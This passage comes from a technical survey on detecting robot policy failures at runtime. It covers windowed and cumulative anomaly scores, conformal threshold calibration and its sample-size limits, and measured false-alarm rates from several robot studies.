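A sliding window responds to several recent scores instead of one. At each step the monitor adds the newest score to a sum and drops the oldest, which gives

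W_t = s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−w+1)

for a window of w frames. The monitor then compares W_t, rather than s_t, with the threshold.

Suppose that normal frames score 5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and that their scores are independent. A glitch raises one frame's score by 6, while a real problem raises every frame's score by 1.5. On a single frame, the glitch adds six standard deviations and the real problem only 1.5. The sum of 10 normal scores averages 50 with a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.2. The glitch adds 6 to this sum, or 1.9 standard deviations, and the real problem adds 15, or 4.7 standard deviations, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean detects only the real problem.

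Summing the scores delays the alarm, because the sum needs about seven of the raised scores to cross the threshold, which takes 0.7 seconds at 10 frames a second. Summing also helps less if normal scores drift up and down together. If they move in step throughout the window, the standard deviation of the sum is 10, and the real problem again stands out by only 1.5 standard deviations.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports fewer false alarms with such sums than with single scores. At the start of an episode, its sum contains fewer than w scores. In the example, three normal frames add up to only 15, so a constant threshold of 59.5 would miss almost any problem in those frames. Dividing the sum by the number of scores in it would avoid this, although the first averages would be noisier.

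### Adding scores over the whole episode

A cumulative score adds up every score since the start of the episode, as the monitors in the box-folding task did. Agia and colleagues chose this form for their measure of how much planned actions change because it can detect both a score that stays slightly too high throughout an episode and high scores that occur more often than usual. With the same normal scores as before, a rise of 0.2 is too small to detect in one frame, but over 200 frames it adds 40 to a total whose standard deviation is about 14.

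As in that task, the total grows even when nothing is wrong. If a successful episode takes 200 frames, its total is about 1,000. With a threshold of 1,100, the monitor raises an alarm after 220 frames even if every frame is normal. It is then partly measuring how long the episode lasts, and a simple time limit would detect the same long failures.

A cumulative score can also respond slowly to a sudden problem. If every score doubles to 10 after frame 20, the total reaches 1,100 only at frame 120, ten seconds after the problem began. The 10-frame window would cross its threshold after two frames.

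*Failure Prediction at Runtime* found that cumulative scores did much better on tasks where failed episodes lasted much longer than successful ones, and concluded that these scores detect failures mainly by their length. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Agia and colleagues' monitor raised its alarm at step 352 on average in the simulated nut task, while successful episodes took an average of 151 steps.

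### Changing the threshold during the task

Normal scores can differ between stages of a task. For example, a hand-held cup may partly block the camera during every grasp and raise the score. A constant threshold has to be high enough to allow for this stage, which makes the monitor less sensitive during all the others.

The simplest solution is to compute the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of the calibration scores at each step t and set

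τ_t = μ_t + z σ_t,

where z = 1.645 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% if the scores at that step are Gaussian. But this is 5% per step, so the false alarms add up over the episode just as before. *Failure Prediction at Runtime* tested this type of threshold and found it more sensitive to failures but also more prone to false alarms. To limit the rate per episode, the developer has to calibrate on whole episodes.

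### Calibrating on whole episodes

Conformal prediction does this by reducing each calibration episode to one number. The developer chooses a limit α for the share of successful episodes that may raise a false alarm, and then follows these steps:

1. Run the policy and keep M successful rollouts that played no part in fitting the score.
2. Compute the score at every step, including any window, and record each rollout's maximum.
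3. Sort the maxima from lowest to highest.
4. Compute k = (M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number, and use the k-th lowest maximum as the threshold τ.
5. During operation, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds τ.

The proof relies on ranks. If the new successful rollout is exchangeable with the calibration rollouts, every ordering of the M + 1 rollouts is equally likely. The new maximum is then equally likely to take any of the M + 1 ranks, and the chance that it exceeds the k-th calibration maximum is at most

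(M + 1 − k)/(M + 1) ≤ α.

An episode raises an alarm exactly when its maximum score exceeds τ, so choosing τ this way limits the false-alarm rate per episode. The frames within a rollout can be correlated in any way. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes, for a two-armed robot, that only the rollouts have to be exchangeable, not the individual time steps. However, ten rollouts count as only ten data points, even if they contain 3,000 frames.

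Suppose the ten maxima are 31, 33, 34, 36, 37, 39, 40, 42, 45 and 52. For α = 10%, k is 9.9 rounded up to 10, so the threshold is 52. For α = 5%, k would be 11, but there is no eleventh value. The highest threshold the data can supply is the highest maximum, k = M, which gives a limit of

1/(M + 1).

Ten rollouts are therefore too few to certify a rate below 1/11, or 9.1%. A limit of 5% requires at least 19 rollouts, and 1% requires at least 99. If the limit is stricter than the number of rollouts supports, only an infinite threshold satisfies it, and the monitor never raises an alarm.

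Robot studies often work close to this limit or beyond it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime* used ten calibration rollouts for each of its two real tasks and averaged its results over ten values of α, from 1% to 10%. Only α = 10% is attainable with ten rollouts.

With so few rollouts, a small difference in the formula also matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the plain 90% quantile of the maxima, without the finite-sample correction, and describes the procedure as conformal prediction. With ten rollouts, a common choice for that quantile is the ninth-smallest value. In the example, this lowers the threshold from 52 to 45 and raises the limit from 9.1% to 18% (2/11). *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which calibrates a monitor based on relations between objects, also omits the correction but describes its error level as approximate for that reason.

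When a monitor has separate colour and depth scores and either can raise an alarm, limiting each score's false-alarm rate to 2.5% keeps the combined rate at or below 5%, but this requires at least 39 rollouts. If both scores must exceed their thresholds to raise an alarm, a 5% limit on each is enough.

### A band around the normal scores

The same method works for a threshold that changes during the task. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* builds such a band by splitting the calibration rollouts into two groups. The first group supplies the mean score μ_t at each step and a width b_t, which can be constant or follow the spread of the scores. For each rollout j in the second group, the developer computes the largest rise above the mean, in units of that width:

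R_j = max over t of (s_t^(j) − μ_t)/b_t.

The developer then sorts these values, picks one as in step 4 and calls it q. The threshold is

τ_t = μ_t + q b_t.

(The paper's appendix prints the difference in R_j with the opposite sign, which would measure drops below the mean. *Foresight* (2026), which monitors long manipulation tasks, gives the sign that an upper threshold needs.)

Suppose normal scores average 12 with a width of 3 during a grasp, and 5 with a width of 1 while the arm carries the cup. If q = 2.5, the threshold is 19.5 during the grasp and 7.5 during the carry. A score of 11 during the carry therefore raises an alarm, but would not if the threshold were 19.5 throughout.

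Splitting the data raises the lowest possible limit, because only the second group determines q. On its real robots, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* used 10 to 23 successes for this group, so the lowest possible limits ranged from 9.1% down to 4.2%. *Foresight* computes the mean and the deviations from the same rollouts. This saves data, but rollouts that helped determine the mean tend to lie closer to it than a new rollout does, so the proof no longer applies exactly.

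Bands can trigger alarms much earlier. When *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* replaced Agia and colleagues' constant threshold with a band, the average alarm in the nut task moved from step 352 to step 119. Alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings, but weighted accuracy improved in only five.

A band also depends on successful episodes following a similar timetable. Suppose one calibration rollout succeeds only on its second grasp, so it scores 12 while the others are already carrying the cup. Its R is (12 − 5)/1 = 7. If the highest R sets q, as it must with few rollouts, the thresholds rise to 12 while carrying and 33 while grasping, and the monitor becomes much less sensitive. If no calibration rollout needed a second grasp, the first episode that needs one during operation will raise a false alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime* suggests a constant threshold for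 tasks that a robot can complete on several timetables. Matching each frame to the most similar stored moment, as Rolland and colleagues do, also avoids a fixed timetable.

### When the guarantee does not hold

Scores tend to be too low on the rollouts they were trained on, so the developer must calibrate on others. *Failure Prediction at Runtime* trained and calibrated its score on the same rollouts. It reports that this worked well in practice, but that its guarantee strictly requires separate data.

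New successful episodes must also be exchangeable with the calibration rollouts, and a covariate shift breaks this condition. If a new lamp adds 25 to every score in the earlier example, the ten maxima range from 56 to 77, all above the threshold of 52. The false-alarm rate is then 100%, even if the arm clears the table every time. The proof is still correct but does not cover episodes under the new lamp. In the real-robot tests in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, some bands calibrated in the original scene flagged every rollout in a changed one. *Foundational World Models* points out that worn hardware and drifting sensors can have the same effect more gradually.

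New tasks cause a similar problem. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a VLA monitor on familiar tasks and describes their exchangeability with unfamiliar ones as approximate. It argues that the thresholds transfer well because successful episodes had similar scores in both groups. This does not guarantee that the thresholds will transfer to tasks it didn't test, and the VLA experiments described earlier exceeded their chosen limits in three of five benchmarks.

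Calibrating under both lamps restores exchangeability if the robot will encounter them in the same proportions as in the calibration data. But the limit on false alarms then applies to the average over both lamps. If one episode in ten takes place under the new lamp, the overall false alarm rate can be 10% even if every one of those episodes raises a false alarm. To limit the rate under each lamp, the alarm must be calibrated separately for each, with at least 19 successful episodes per lamp for a limit of 5%.

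Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. A limit of 5% per episode still allows an average of six false alarms an hour if the robot completes 120 episodes in that time.

### How many successful runs a test needs

The conformal limit on the false-alarm rate holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have collected, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. Suppose the threshold is the highest score in M successful calibration rollouts. The false-alarm rate exceeds r only if none of those rollouts is among the fraction r of successful rollouts with the highest maximum scores. If the rollouts are independent and the scores vary continuously, this has probability (1 − r)^M. With M = 10, there is a 5% chance that the monitor will stop more than 26% of successful episodes.

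The same formula describes a test on new runs. If a monitor raises no false alarm in n independent successful runs, the highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves

(1 − r)^n = 0.05.

For 30 runs, r is 9.5%, so even with no false alarms, the true rate could still be nearly one in ten. With one false alarm, the upper limit rises to 14.9%.

| Successful runs | Lowest limit α if used for calibration | Highest rate compatible with no false alarms if used for testing |
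|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| 19 | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

At 30 seconds each, 299 successful runs take about two and a half hours, not counting failed runs and the time to reset the table. The test runs must be separate from the calibration runs, and the result holds only for the conditions tested.

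## False-alarm rates measured on real robot video

A conformal limit controls the false-alarm rate only for runs that resemble the calibration runs, so the rate in other conditions has to be measured. Few studies have measured it on real robot video. The drone and wheeled-robot studies below have tens of thousands of labelled frames but report only AUROC. The robot-arm studies count false alarms per episode but have only 20 to 50 test episodes per setting.

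### Drones and wheeled robots

Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues published three sets of recordings with *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (2022). The sets contain 207,717 frames, more than two thirds of them from a simulated drone in a tunnel. The real recordings are 12,040 greyscale frames from a drone in a factory and 52,607 colour frames from a wheeled robot in the service corridors under a university building.

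The score was intended for a drone that inspects water tunnels several kilometres long, out of contact with its operators. When the score rises, the drone abandons its mission and flies back. The researchers argue that this is better than a crash, which would destroy both the drone and any record of the cause. Their argument depends on how many flights would be cut short by false alarms, which the paper does not report.

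The score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on normal frames. One version shrinks the whole frame from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels. The others shrink it less or not at all, cut out random 64 × 64 pixel patches and combine the patches' errors, for example by averaging them. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for each kind of anomaly in the real recordings. The frame counts and hazard labels come from *Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots*, where "sometimes" means the hazard depends on the case.

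| Anomaly | Frames | Hazard | Whole frame | Patches of 1/4 of the frame | Patches of 1/64 of the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: mist | 2,812 | No | 95 | 25 | 10 |
| Factory: tape across the path | 365 | Yes | 48 | 17 | 25 |
| Corridor: camera defect | 1,727 | Yes | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Corridor: unusual floor mat | 667 | No | 85 | 38 | 59 |
| Corridor: cable on the floor | 1,820 | Sometimes | 70 | 81 | 68 |
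| Corridor: person | 1,196 | Sometimes | 67 | 73 | 51 |
| Corridor: cellophane | 1,658 | Sometimes | 66 | 70 | 73 |
| Corridor: water | 469 | Sometimes | 63 | 81 | 72 |
| Corridor: screws | 559 | Sometimes | 48 | 30 | 55 |
| Corridor: hanging cable | 284 | No | 44 | 41 | 60 |

Across all anomalies, the whole-frame version reached 90% in the factory and 74% in the corridors, but both averages overstate how well it works. The factory average mostly reflects the harmless mist. Frames showing the tape, which could bring the drone down, scored no higher than normal ones. The corridor average includes camera defects such as a dirty lens, which the score separated perfectly from normal frames. Without them, the average weighted by frame count falls to about 67%.

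Patches help with small things such as puddles and cables, but they fail badly on mist. A small patch of mist has little contrast and is easy to rebuild, like the plain board in the earlier example, so nine times out of ten the misty frame scored as more normal than the clear one. On the real recordings, one of the patch versions did better than the whole-frame version on six of the ten kinds of anomaly, including people, although the paper concludes that the whole-frame version detects most anomalies best. The best patch size differs between kinds, and a developer cannot know in advance which kind the robot will meet.

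*Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection* adds a normalising flow to the autoencoder. The combined model's AUROC was three points higher than the whole-frame autoencoder's in the factory, at 93%, and two points lower in the corridors, at 72%. The paper also labels an anomaly as geometric if an ideal depth sensor could perceive it. Mist, mats, screws, cellophane and water are not geometric, and they account for 53% of the real anomalous frames.

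These AUROCs imply many false alarms. By the Gaussian estimate used earlier for the walking robot, a detector with an AUROC of 67% catches about 15% of anomalous frames when it falsely flags 5% of normal ones. At 30 frames a second, that is 90 false alarms per minute of normal video. The estimate is rough, and real performance could well be worse, because Mantegazza and colleagues left out frames in which the anomaly was not clearly visible and chose the autoencoder's bottleneck size by its performance on the test frames.

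In a demonstration on factory video, the whole-frame version raised an alarm first in the mist and then at the tape. This is consistent with the tape's AUROC of 48%, because the tape fills more of the view as the drone approaches, and a single high score is enough to stop the drone even if the monitor failed to detect the tape in most earlier frames. The factory's continuous test video contains only 553 frames, or about 18 seconds, which is far too short to show how often false alarms would stop the drone.

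### Training with some known anomalies

A robot's operators usually have a few recordings of things that went wrong. Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, use such recordings to train a flow. An autoencoder trained on normal images first reduces each frame to 128 numbers. The novelty score is the flow's negative log-likelihood L for these numbers. To the usual training loss, the new method adds a penalty for each pair of a normal frame x_n and a known anomaly x_a:

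max(0, γ + L(x_n) − L(x_a)).

The penalty disappears once the anomaly scores at least γ higher than the normal frame. With γ = 10 and a normal frame that scores 100, a puddle that scores 104 gives a penalty of 6, and one that scores 110 or more gives none. A plain classifier trained on the same examples would learn to separate those particular anomalies from normal frames, and might treat a new kind of anomaly as normal. The flow still has to model the normal frames, so an unfamiliar frame can score high even if it resembles none of the examples.

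The researchers tested this on a larger set of corridor recordings, with 132,838 frames and 16 kinds of anomaly. They staged most anomalies, but some, such as people walking by, occurred by chance. The test set came from separate sequences and had 46,585 normal and 9,515 anomalous frames. According to the paper, even a small number of known anomalies improved detection significantly, and the method outperformed the alternatives.

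The examples cannot recover information that the autoencoder discards. It receives the frame at 64 × 64 pixels, so a screw 16 pixels wide in the original shrinks to two. It has also learned to represent only normal corridors, and the added penalty does not change the autoencoder.

### Folding a towel and wiping up a spill

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* tested its scores on a station with two robot arms. In one task, the arms fold a red towel twice and push it to the corner of the table. In the other, one arm stands a fallen cup upright and the other wipes up the spill with a white towel. The scores use camera features and the robot's state, which together total 4,176 numbers for the first task and 6,220 for the second.

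The researchers changed each task in ways that still let the policy succeed sometimes. They pulled the red towel out of place after the first fold, or started with it crumpled and put a blue spatula beside it. In the spill task, they replaced the white towel with a green one. The policy succeeded in 90% of 50 episodes with the pulled towel, 58% with the crumpled one and 40% with the green one.

They tried two ways of setting the alarm threshold, both with a false-alarm limit of 5% per episode. One used successful episodes from the original scene. With this threshold, most of the scores got worse when the starting scene had changed, as the earlier lamp example suggests. The other used successful episodes from the changed scene itself. This works better, but the developer has to know about the change in advance and collect successful episodes there. With the green towel, where 40% of attempts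 succeeded, collecting 20 successes takes about 50 attempts.

The paper suggests that some flagged successes should perhaps count as failures, because the robot moved slowly or jerkily in the changed scenes. An operator may want to know about such runs. But relabelling episodes because the monitor flagged them would make any monitor look better, so evaluators have to set the standard for a good run before they know the scores.

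The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 74%. The average TPR and TNR therefore add up to 148%, which fixes the relation between the two error rates:

false-alarm rate = TPR − 48 percentage points.

At an average TPR of 80%, the monitors stopped 32% of successful episodes, and at 60% they stopped 12%. A developer should expect somewhat worse results, because these averages use whichever score turned out best in each setting. The flow score logpZO came first in 7 of 12 comparisons on these tasks. A simpler score, the distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres in the training features, came first in one. Random network distillation was often among the top three but never came first.

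Half of those comparisons use a measure called weighted accuracy, which says little about false alarms. If β is the share of episodes that succeed, it is

β × TPR + (1 − β) × TNR.

Ordinary accuracy reverses these weights. If the policy succeeds in 90% of episodes, a monitor that raises an alarm in every episode has a weighted accuracy of 90%, even though it stops every successful run.

The number of successful test episodes was also small. In the tests with a threshold from the changed scene, only 6 of the 20 episodes with the green towel succeeded, so one false alarm changes the rate by 17 percentage points. Even with no false alarms in six runs, the true rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Varying the chosen limit between 1% and 10% had little effect on the real robot, because with so few calibration episodes, different limits often select the same threshold.

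### Folding a rope and pushing a chair

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports the TPR and TNR of each score on two real tasks. An arm folds a rope into a pretzel shape, and a mobile robot pushes a chair under a table. The chair recordings come from Agia and colleagues. Each task had 10 successful episodes for calibration and 20 for testing.

All the test episodes had altered starting conditions. The researchers moved the rope, or twisted it about its own axis so that it sprang back after the robot put it down. The twist is not visible in an episode's first image. Half of the rope episodes and about two thirds of the chair episodes succeeded.

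The paper compares three novelty scores computed on the policy's own features. The clustering score was the worst of the three at telling failures from successes. It caught every failure in the two real-robot tasks, but it also flagged 70% of the successful rope episodes and all the successful chair episodes. Across the paper's five tasks, three of them simulated, its per-episode false-alarm rate averaged 76%. The flow score logpZO had a false-alarm rate of 24% on the rope task and 17% on the chair task, but it caught only 54% of the rope failures.

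Random network distillation had a false-alarm rate in between the others with the rope, at 33%, and a rate of 39% with the chair. The chair result had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across five random seeds. Both of its networks start from random weights, so chance can determine whether the monitor is usable. A developer should train several monitors and compare their scores on held-out successes before relying on one.

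The paper's complete method raises an alarm only when the random network distillation score and a measure of uncertainty in the planned actions are both high. It caught every failure in both tasks. Its false-alarm rate was 30% for the rope, or about 3 of 10 successful episodes, and 7% for the chair, or about one successful episode. These rates are imprecise because there were so few episodes. For 3 false alarms in 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%. The method's advantage over logpZO on the chair is one or two episodes.

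The table shows how much the results depend on the alarm rule and the type of threshold. The rates are averages per episode over all five tasks, in per cent.

| Alarm when | Threshold | TPR | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Conformal, constant | 59 | 13 |
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 72 | 16 |
| Both scores are high | Set separately at each step | 91 | 35 |
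| Either score is high | Conformal, constant | 93 | 57 |
| Either score is high | Conformal band | 98 | 82 |
| Either score is high | Set separately at each step | 100 | 95 |

The paper's main results use the third row. Suppose a robot runs 120 episodes an hour and fails in 5% of them. The third row's rates would then give about 40 false alarms an hour and 5 or 6 correct ones, so about one alarm in eight would be correct. The conformal band would give about 18 false alarms and 4 correct ones. The researchers note that the better choice depends on the work. A robot assisting in surgery may need the early warnings, whereas in a warehouse a person has to check every alarm and a misplaced object does little harm.

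#### Single frames and time windows

The paper also compares scores summed over a window of steps with scores from a single step. With single-step scores, the monitors flagged most successful episodes. Windows greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. But this comparison used a separate threshold for each step, and such thresholds do not limit the false-alarm rate per episode. When the researchers tuned random network distillation alone, the best settings were a window of one step and a constant conformal threshold. So a window is not always needed if the threshold already accounts for the highest score in an episode.

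The complete method used windows of 25 and 50 steps, but no chair episode lasted more than 22. Both sums therefore covered everything since the start of the episode, as a cumulative score would. Alarms came at about step 6 on average, and the average episode lasted 8 steps, so the alarms did not merely reflect how long failures lasted.

### Why the measured rates exceed the chosen limits

*Failure Prediction at Runtime* averages its results over false-alarm limits from 1% to 10% per episode, for an average limit of 5.5%. When an alarm required both scores to be high, the conformal thresholds gave false-alarm rates of 13% and 16%. When one high score was enough, the measured rates were 57% and 82%, although the combined limit would average at most 11%.

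The main reason is probably that the test scenes differ from the calibration scenes. In the two simulated tasks with blocks, only about a third of the successful test episodes had familiar scenes, and in the two real tasks none did. The researchers give the same explanation and note that the guarantee holds only for familiar scenes.

Small calibration sets add to the problem. Each real task had only ten calibration episodes, and the monitors had also trained on those episodes. The researchers suggest that larger, separate calibration sets would bring the false-alarm rates closer to the limits, but such sets would not help with a new rope position unless they included it.

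The researchers also used the test tasks to choose the settings. For each method, they tried windows of 1 to 50 steps and three types of threshold, then reported the combination with the best average result over all five tasks. The reported results therefore overstate how well the methods would perform on a new task.

The measure they optimised also gives more weight to early alarms than to a low false-alarm rate. It works like balanced accuracy, except that a correct alarm counts for less the later it comes. If a monitor catches every failure, moving its alarms from halfway through the longest allowed episode to a tenth of the way through raises the measure by 20 percentage points, as much as cutting the false-alarm rate by 40 points. For the complete method, this search selected a threshold that is set separately at each step.

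The search also makes the scores hard to compare. The clustering score's average false-alarm rate of 76% comes from the same permissive type of threshold, while logpZO's average of 16% comes from a constant conformal threshold, so part of the gap is due to the thresholds. logpZO raised fewer false alarms but missed 45% of failures.

### Alarms per hour

None of these studies reports how many false alarms a robot raises per hour over long periods of normal operation, which is the figure an operator would need. The largest set of normal test data, in the outlier-exposure study, has 46,585 frames, which would be about 26 minutes of video at 30 frames a second.

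If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is exp(−λt). If a test of t hours produces no false alarms, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/t per hour. A 26-minute test with no false alarms would still allow a rate of about seven an hour. To show that a robot raises at most one per eight-hour shift, the developer would need about 24 hours of normal operation without a false alarm. The recording should cover different times of day, since a morning test would miss false alarms caused by a lamp that is on only in the evening.

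The table collects the measured rates. A dash marks a figure that the study does not state as a number.

| Study | Robot and task | Input and score | Calibration / test data | Unit | TPR | False-alarm rate | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sensing Anomalies* | Drone in a factory | Greyscale camera, autoencoder | None / 6,001 frames | Frame | – | – | AUROC 90% |
| *Sensing Anomalies* | Wheeled robot in corridors | Colour camera, autoencoder | None / 17,971 frames | Frame | – | – | AUROC 74% |
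| *Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection* | Drone in a factory | Camera, autoencoder and flow | None / factory frames | Frame | – | – | AUROC 93% |
| *Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection* | Wheeled robot in corridors | Camera, autoencoder and flow | None / corridor frames | Frame | – | – | AUROC 72% |
| *Reliable Robotic Task Execution* | Arm reaching for a door handle | Euclidean distance | The same 692 frames for both | Frame | 82% | 7% | – |
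| Wellhausen and colleagues | Four-legged robot on rough ground | Colour and depth, flow | None / about 1,000 patches | Patch | 95% | 57% | AUROC 85% |
| *SAFE: Multitask Failure Detection* | Arm, 13 tasks | VLA features, nearest neighbour | 60 episodes per task in all | Episode | – | – | AUROC 80% on seen tasks, 60% on unseen |
| *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* | Two arms, towel and spill | Cameras and robot state, best score per setting | 17–30 / 20–50 episodes | Episode | – | – | Balanced accuracy about 74% |
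| *Failure Prediction at Runtime* | Arm folding a rope | Policy features, clustering | 10 / 20 episodes | Episode | 100% | 70% | – |
| | | Policy features, logpZO | | Episode | 54% | 24% | – |
| | | Policy features, random network distillation | | Episode | 77% | 33% | – |
| | | The same, with action uncertainty also required | | Episode | 100% | 30% | – |
| *Failure Prediction at Runtime* | Mobile robot pushing a chair | Policy features, clustering | 10 / 20 episodes | Episode | 100% | 100% | – |
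| | | Policy features, logpZO | | Episode | 100% | 17% | – |
| | | Policy features, random network distillation | | Episode | 98% | 39% | – |
| | | The same, with action uncertainty also required | | Episode | 100% | 7% | – |

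## Separating harmless novelty from coming failure

Many of the false alarms in these tests were responses to real changes. The researchers crumpled the towel or moved the rope, the score rose, and the robot often finished the task anyway. *EqC* (2026), a paper on lifelong robot learning, argues that novelty is the wrong thing to monitor, because an adaptable policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene and fail in a familiar one through a slip, a hidden object or small control errors that add up.

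The table-clearing arm can meet all four combinations.

| | The arm clears the table | The arm fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | The usual cups reach the tray under the usual lamp. The score is low, and no alarm is needed. | A cup slips out of the gripper in the usual arrangement. The score stays low, and the monitor misses the failure. |
| Novel scene | The cups reach the tray under a warmer lamp. The score is high, and the robot stops for nothing. | The gripper closes badly on the unknown glass and knocks it over. The score is high, and the alarm is correct. |

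Even a perfect novelty detector, which flags every episode in a novel scene and no others, makes both kinds of mistake. Let q be the share of episodes in novel scenes, f_n the failure rate there and f_f the failure rate in familiar scenes. The detector's precision is f_n, and it catches this share of failures:

TPR = q f_n / (q f_n + (1 − q) f_f).

In the box-folding task, the policy failed in 59% of episodes with new box sizes and 9% of those with familiar sizes. If one box in ten had a new size, a perfect novelty detector would catch only 42% of the failures, and 41% of its alarms would be false. Novelty alarms are even less useful for predicting failure when the policy usually succeeds in new scenes. With the towel pulled out of place, the policy succeeded in 90% of episodes, so nine alarms in ten would be false.

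### Why novelty still matters

A novelty alarm can be useful even if it doesn't predict failure, because it marks a scene in which nobody has yet shown that the policy works. Suppose stopping the arm takes an operator one minute, and cleaning up a broken glass takes 20. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of breakage is above 1/20, or 5%. If the arm has cleared the usual table 99 times without a failure, its failure rate there is below about 3% at 95% confidence, so it should carry on. If the table holds an unfamiliar kind of glass, there are no earlier runs to go by, and the rate could be far above 5%.

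This reason for stopping disappears as evidence accumulates. After 59 runs with the glass and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate falls below 5%. The operator can then add those runs to the reference data, which lowers the score for similar scenes.

A novelty score also needs no examples of failure, whereas a detector trained on failures may not recognise new kinds. However, a novelty score may still miss a failure in a familiar scene, such as the cup slipping. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* addresses part of the problem by requiring both uncertain actions and unusual observations before predicting failure. The methods below add other kinds of information.

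### Asking a vision-language model about flagged frames

Rolland and colleagues call their monitor for robot arms FIDeL. It keeps the novelty score but gives a vision-language model the final decision. With the stored mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature f at moment t and image position p, the cost of matching a new patch at position p* is

M_t(p, p*) = √( Σ_f ((z_{p*,f} − μ_{t,p,f}) / σ_{t,p,f})² ).

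FIDeL then uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match all the new patches to all the stored ones. If an image has P patches, the matching weights γ must add up to 1/P for each new patch and 1/P for each stored patch. The frame's score is the lowest total cost over all moments of the task:

s = min over t of [ min over γ of Σ γ(p, p*) M_t(p, p*) ].

An exact solution is slow to compute, so FIDeL uses an approximation.

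To see the effect of the matching rule, suppose a stored moment has two patches, a cup on the left and bare table on the right. Matching cup to cup or table to table gives a mismatch score of 1, and matching cup to table gives 9.

| New frame | Same position only | Nearest stored patch | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on the right, table on the left | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| A cup on each side | 5 | 1 | 5 |

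Optimal transport tolerates the moved cup because a patch can match a stored patch at a different position. It still detects the extra cup because the single stored cup patch cannot match both cups. But if the policy can grasp a cup only at its usual place, optimal transport will miss the coming failure when the cup is moved.

#### Thresholds by time and image region

FIDeL sets a separate limit for each patch at each moment:

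τ_{p,t} = m_{p,t} + h ρ_{p,t}.

Here m is the average normal score, ρ reflects how much normal scores vary at that place and time, and h is a common width. As with the earlier conformal band, one group of calibration demonstrations sets m and another sets h. With 40 demonstrations, for example, 20 would supply the reference data, 10 would set m and 10 would set h. With only 10 setting h, the false-alarm limit could not go below 9.1%.

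The percentage of patches that must exceed their limits determines how small an object the monitor can detect. If it is 2% and the image has 256 patches, at least six must exceed their limits, so a glass that affects only four never triggers an alarm. The developer can also mask parts of the image that don't matter, such as the floor behind the table.

The filter is the vision-language model Qwen 2.5-7B. For each anomalous frame, it receives a written description of the task, the frame, the matching demonstration frame and a heatmap of the unusual patches. It needs no failure examples, but it needs enough computing power to run a large model. Rolland and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms would slow the system down.

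#### Results on BotFails and soldering

The BotFails dataset contains ten real tasks, six domestic and four industrial, including clearing dishes, pouring coffee and sorting screws. A person controlled the arm and produced both harmless anomalies and failures. In a second test, a learned policy soldered on its own. This test has fewer kinds of anomaly, but the errors come from the policy itself.

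The table gives the AUROC per frame, in per cent. Every anomaly counts as a positive here, including harmless ones.

| Score | BotFails, ten tasks | Autonomous soldering |
|---|---|---|
| FIDeL, before thresholds and filter | 70.5 | 86.7 |
| logpZO | 65.2 | 82.6 |
| Flow log-likelihood | 58.3 | 76.2 |
| Autoencoder | 49.9 | 81.1 |

FIDeL came first on both datasets, but on soldering its lead over logpZO almost disappeared when the researchers gave each method its best threshold. FIDeL's F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, was then 78.3%, compared with 78.0% for logpZO. The autoencoder did no better than chance on BotFails but nearly matched logpZO on soldering, so a good result on one task is weak evidence that a method will work on others.

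These figures measure novelty detection. To measure failure detection, Rolland and colleagues relabelled the harmless anomalies as normal. On soldering, the detector's per-frame TNR then fell by 23 percentage points, because alarms on those anomalies now counted as false. With the vision-language model added, the system reached a per-frame TPR of 85.8% and TNR of 74.8%, apparently also on soldering, so it still flagged about one in four frames that showed no failure.

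The filter can only remove alarms, so it cannot raise the TPR. If a detector flags 95% of failure frames and the model wrongly removes the alarms on a tenth of those, the TPR drops to 85.5%. In a soldering episode the researchers show in detail, the filter removed false alarms but also some alarms for real failures. They describe the number of added misses as small but give no rate.

Some failures leave no evidence in a single frame. If the task is to press buttons in a particular order, each press can look normal even when the order is wrong. FIDeL matches a frame to any similar moment, so it can miss such errors, as Rolland and colleagues acknowledge. A vision-language model can also misinterpret an image. In his box-folding experiments, Agia prompted the model with detailed questions about the positions of the box and its lids, but this barely changed its performance.

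### Keeping the robot safe while a slow model answers

A flying drone, unlike a stationary arm, may crash while waiting for a model's output. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) combines a fast novelty score with a slower language model and a planner that allows for the language model's delay.

The fast check works on a text description of the scene. An object detector can supply the names of the objects in view, and a small language model turns the text into an embedding. The simplest score is nearest-neighbour with k = 1, based on cosine similarity.

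The threshold is the 95th percentile of the normal scores, which are computed by comparing each normal embedding only to the others. In these tests, accuracy changed little between scores based on one nearest neighbour, several neighbours or the Mahalanobis distance. Accuracy depended more on how many of the normal objects and situations the stored examples covered.

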